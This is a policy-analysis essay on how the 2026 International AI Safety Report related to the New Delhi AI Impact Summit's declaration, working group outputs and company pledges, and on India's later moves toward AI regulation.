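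Bengio's proposal to add policy options came out of this discussion. He thought a step was missing between the scientific evidence and a political decision, and that economists and social scientists could help provide it. The options would include doing nothing.

A list of policy options would make the report more useful to a ministry with few experts, but it would also make the report harder to keep neutral. The UK government's 2024 principles require neutrality on policy, and deciding which options are reasonable is partly a political judgement. Governments that now accept the report because it places no obligations on them might be warier of such a list. The United States declined to back the report even without one.

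## Did the report influence what the summit agreed?

The New Delhi Declaration never mentions the International AI Safety Report. It also doesn't contain the words "safety" or "risk", although the first summit in the series, in 2023, was called the AI Safety Summit. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published the final text with a list of 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

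The declaration has a short section on each of the summit's seven themes. In the two-paragraph section closest to the report's subject, the endorsers call secure, trustworthy and robust AI "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits" and say it remains important to understand "potential security aspects" better. They recognise the value of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also recognise two products of the summit's own working group, the Trusted AI Commons and a guidance note. The word "voluntary" appears three times in this section and ten times in the whole declaration.

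The section's heading in the declaration is "Secure and Trusted AI", though Indian officials had called the theme and its working group "Safe and Trusted AI". Another theme changed similarly, from "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" to "Access for Social Empowerment", and the word "inclusion" appears nowhere in the declaration. The United States had stayed out of the Paris declaration on inclusive AI a year earlier but endorsed this one. The drafters may have chosen wording that it could accept, but this is a guess.

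Some phrases in this section could refer to material in the report, but they would also fit almost any document on technology policy. "Industry-led voluntary measures" might refer to the Frontier AI Safety Frameworks, and "technical solutions" to the safeguards that developers build around their models. In *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, Sharma (2026) attributes the generic wording to the number of parties that had to agree.

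One sentence in the declaration that the report's evidence should have changed concerns open-source AI. In the report, Bengio and colleagues weighed the benefits of open-weight models against the danger of misuse. The declaration's endorsers say that open-source AI applications can make AI easier to scale, replicate and adapt, with "where appropriate" as the only qualification. The drafters mentioned these benefits but not the dangers, although the comparison is imperfect because applications are not quite the same as model weights.

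The declaration's failure to name the report is weaker evidence than it may seem. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that the declaration doesn't mention the UN's new scientific panel on AI or its Global Dialogue on AI Governance either. Every initiative the declaration names came out of the summit. Governments have named the report when they wanted to. In an earlier text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, apparently from the Seoul summit, they said they intended to use assessments such as the report "to guide and align" their policies. The New Delhi text contains no comparable statement.

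### What the drafts show

On 10 February, a week after the report came out, diplomats in Brussels received a revised draft of the declaration, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). Its security section is identical to the final one. In the rest of the text, the drafters later corrected only a few spelling and grammar mistakes and added the list of endorsers.

Three days later, the same text went to national delegations in the Council of the EU's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026). So the wording was settled, at least for the Europeans, before the summit opened on 16 February. Bengio's keynote and the session on the report came too late to affect it. The Indian government delayed the declaration's publication by a day, until 21 February. According to an AFP story in Free Malaysia Today (2026), it did so to collect more signatures.

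Any influence on the wording must have come before 10 February. The draft was "revised", so at least one earlier version existed, but none appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether the security section changed in the week after the report's publication. Preparations had begun before that week. The Council of the EU's *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions* (2026), dated 15 January, concerns the European Commission's plan to join talks on a declaration.

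Negotiators could have drawn on the 2025 edition or its updates, which were public. An Atlantic Council article had discussed the October update before the summit. Members of the report's Expert Advisory Panel had also seen a draft of the 2026 edition. Earlier influence is therefore possible, but nothing in the declaration is specific enough to trace back to the report.

### One text for opposite policies

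The United States endorsed the declaration a few weeks after declining to back the report. On 20 February, the White House official Michael Kratsios told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Perrigo, 2026, *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says*, TIME). The same day, the United States and India signed a separate statement promising an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation".

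The European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), also published on 20 February, presents the EU's endorsement as part of its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Both governments could sign the same text because it placed no obligations on them.

Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, told AFP that American support showed the agenda was "AI-industry approved" and did not meaningfully protect the public. Sharma saw the breadth of support as a good sign, since Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran, had all endorsed the same document. Getting those governments to agree on anything is an achievement, but Kak is right that the agreement offers the public little protection. It's less clear that the industry's approval explains this, because governments that want to regulate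 AI also endorsed the agreement.

### The Trusted AI Commons and the guidance note

Ravindran's working group on safe and trusted AI produced work with more substance than the declaration. The group had co-chairs from Brazil and Japan, and its members were countries and international organisations, with no companies. Singh and Ravindran discussed its two main products in the interview with Carnegie India.

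The Trusted AI Commons is a voluntary repository of benchmarks, testing protocols and good practices. Ravindran said developing countries lack a clear idea of what safety means for them, as well as the tools and data to test AI systems before using them. The repository should help a health ministry, for instance, find a test designed for places with few resources or little data. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia supported the idea, he said, and the OECD agreed to point to the repository's resources from its own collections.

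This could help with the weak performance in neglected languages that Bengio and colleagues describe. But the Chennai conference had already discussed the idea before the 2026 report came out. The Commons had too little money to develop new tests. In June 2026, four months after the summit, it had not launched, although work on gathering resources had started.

The guidance note lists the issues that a national AI policy should address. Twenty-two countries endorsed it, about a quarter as many as endorsed the declaration. It covers regulation and what Ravindran calls enablement, such as training people and providing computing power. It sets no rules for countries to adopt, and Ravindran thought almost none of its supporters would have accepted a version that did.

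He also said that the working group's first draft of the note borrowed principles from India's AI governance guidelines, which a committee under him had written. He mentioned no other source, including the International AI Safety Report, but Singh had asked him only about the Indian guidelines. As a member of the report's advisory panel, he may well have brought some of its ideas to the working group.

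### What the companies promised

On 19 February, AI companies announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, two voluntary pledges separate from the declaration. Under the first, they will share anonymised, aggregated information about how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs, skills and productivity, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. The second is about evaluating AI across languages and cultures. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists eleven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and four Indian developers, among them Sarvam AI.

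Fortune (2026) overstated these pledges by calling them "a pair of safety commitments". Perrigo noted that they make no overt mention of the earlier summits' efforts to coordinate action on AI risks. Neither pledge concerns thresholds for dangerous capabilities, although Vaishnaw highlighted such thresholds in his foreword to the report.

Even so, the two pledges are the closest match between the report and anything agreed in New Delhi. Better usage data and multilingual tests would help fill two gaps that Bengio and colleagues had identified, in research on jobs and in neglected languages. Ravindran also counts job displacement as a safety issue, because he doesn't think AI is ready to act independently, so the first pledge is about safety by his definition.

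The match doesn't show that the report influenced the summit, because India had its own reasons to want both things. Human capital and inclusion were two of its themes before the report appeared, and India, with its many languages, didn't need a foreign report to learn that models work badly in some of them. The pledges were also weak. Ravindran said the guarantees were kept "lightweight" and that two companies, which he didn't name, had declined to sign. He considered the result a reasonable achievement regardless of the follow-up, because the companies had at least publicly committed to thinking about the Global South.

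### Was safety sidelined?

The texts support the criticism that the New Delhi summit sidelined safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise describes a summit centred on AI's real-world impact.

The most alarming predictions at the summit came from the companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said early forms of superintelligence might be only a couple of years away. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. According to Perrigo, they spoke to a hall that was more than half empty because the organisers had restricted entry at short notice. By then, governments had settled on a declaration that mentions neither possibility.

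A stronger declaration might not have changed much. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, told TIME that frontier AI is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China, that other countries have hardly any leverage over it. That makes it hard to blame India for failing to secure binding rules. It is less of an excuse for the declaration's wording, since India didn't need leverage over American companies to include a sentence about severe risks, though the United States might then not have endorsed the declaration.

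Ravindran rejects the charge, partly because he thinks the summit discussed safety a great deal. He estimated, without giving a count, that more than 60 percent of its events and discussions focused on "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Carnegie India's notes for the episode replace this with "safety, trust, and cross-border collaboration". Leaving out access makes the claim much stronger, because access was central to India's development agenda and his figure could be accurate even if very few sessions dealt with safety.

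The evidence better supports a more modest claim, that the summit's sessions covered safety more than the declaration did. Brookings, whose authors attended, lists AI safety and testing among the subjects of multiple discussions, along with AI sovereignty and the growing importance of the Global South. Nobody seems to have published a tally, though.

Ravindran also argued that existential risk is the wrong starting point for the Global South. His figure of "a 0.0001 percent existential risk from AI" is rhetorical, and Bengio and colleagues give no probability for such an outcome. But his underlying point is reasonable. Where the alternative to an AI health service may be no service at all, delay can harm people, and that harm is easy to miss in a discussion that begins with extinction.

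However, this argument is about what to discuss first, and applies to only one part of the report. Much of the rest is about fraud, cyberattacks and systems that give wrong answers. A country that uses AI for basic services is more exposed to these problems than one that uses it for convenience. Ravindran accepts that countries need guardrails as they deploy AI. His argument therefore justifies a summit that began with benefits, but it doesn't explain why the declaration should avoid the word "risk".

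### The complaint about present harms

According to JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026), the human rights group Amnesty International said the summit failed to secure concrete commitments to stop "destructive practices" by governments and companies, such as predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare administration. In its view, voluntary pledges cannot replace laws that prevent abuses and give victims a remedy.

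Mishi Choudhary, a technology lawyer and civil liberties activist, told TIME she was still waiting for discussions of job losses, power infrastructure and the effect on artists. Perrigo also found little mention of the threat that AI coding tools might pose to India's huge technology workforce. The declaration does include retraining, so the drafters had considered AI's effect on jobs, but they treated it as a matter of skills and did not mention unemployment.

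Defenders can reply that a non-binding summit was never going to produce enforceable rights, and that India was acting through its own laws. In February, the government began requiring online platforms to remove AI-generated content within three hours of a court or competent authority flagging it. This rule addresses some worries about deepfakes but not Amnesty's main examples, in which the state is often using the technology.

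Adopting the International AI Safety Report in full wouldn't have satisfied Amnesty either. The 2026 edition leaves out bias and privacy, and it covers only general-purpose AI, which excludes many policing and welfare systems. Some of the summit's critics wanted the focus on catastrophic risks that Bletchley Park had, while others thought governments were neglecting people whom AI was already harming.

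### Can safety serve development?

Josephine Teo and Ashwini Vaishnaw suggested that countries need not choose between safety and development. Teo's comparison with aviation implies that a country can't rely heavily on AI unless it is made safe, and Vaishnaw's foreword ties safety to inclusion. His remarks at the summit were more direct than the declaration. "We must also find collective solutions for mitigating risks," he said, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, and he wanted human safety and dignity "at the heart of AI".

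The declaration similarly treats trustworthy AI as the basis for economic benefits. This reasoning works well for harms that users notice. People will abandon a medical chatbot that gives bad advice, so its developer and the health ministry both gain from making it reliable.

Treating safety purely as a route to adoption works less well when the harm falls on someone other than the customer. A model that helps a criminal attack a hospital's network may be very useful to its ordinary customers, and its sales may not suffer. Open-weight models pose a similar problem. Ravindran considers open-source models a net positive for safety, and he may be right, but a government still has to weigh the gains against the danger. This approach makes it easy to skip that step.

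### After the summit

By June the argument had moved on, and Ravindran was worried about models that could find software vulnerabilities and exploit them in several steps without human help. He said people had not expected this, and that open-weight models with significant abilities were even more concerning. He expected software developers to adapt by routinely including AI checks in their testing. But India would have to rely on someone else's frontier models for this, and the most capable ones came from only two countries. Ravindran thought India should try to join those two, and that access was now something governments had to negotiate.

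The UN's scientific panel, which Ravindran joined after the New Delhi summit, presented its first annual report in July 2026. The panel's mandate covers the opportunities and social effects of AI as well as the risks, so it could give governments evidence on both sides of the New Delhi argument. The International AI Safety Report now competes with another international scientific assessment for governments' attention.

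Indian officials became more willing to regulate AI. S. Krishnan of Vaishnaw's ministry said in July that the time had probably come to consider a separate AI law, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026). In September, the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, warned that AI could enable cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation, according to Chatterjee's *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* (2026). Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) attributed the renewed debate over binding oversight to recent incidents involving AI agents.

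Ravindran's emphasis had shifted too. In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) called for independent checks on AI systems, tiered rules on access and mandatory incident reporting. They praised India's governance guidelines but said the country still needed full-time experts to measure and inspect AI. These proposals go well beyond the guidance note he had defended in June, though he was now writing about policy for India rather than for 22 countries.

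An opinion article, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026), made a related demand on 1 October, warning that if India waits, others will define AI safety for the developing world. India already had an IndiaAI Safety Institute, so the headline suggests that the existing body was not enough. A few days later, experts in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) asked for rules suited to India on deepfakes, cyberattacks and other AI risks.

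There was still a case for putting development first. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) argued that because India is not yet pushing the frontier of AI, wider adoption and its consequences are more immediate concerns than an existential threat. Ravindran took a similar position in June. These concerns have become harder to separate, though, because a country can suffer an AI-enabled cyberattack without having built a frontier model.

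On 8 October, Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month and called safety "the most important point". The paper would cover deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills, and he wanted industry to take main responsibility for the risks, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). Two weeks later, he said the risks had crossed a threshold that called for a law, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law* (2026).

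The paper then missed its deadline. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that Vaishnaw's ministry blamed the delay on developments in advanced models. This is an example of the evidence dilemma, since the ministry was now waiting because of the same rapid progress that had persuaded it to regulate.
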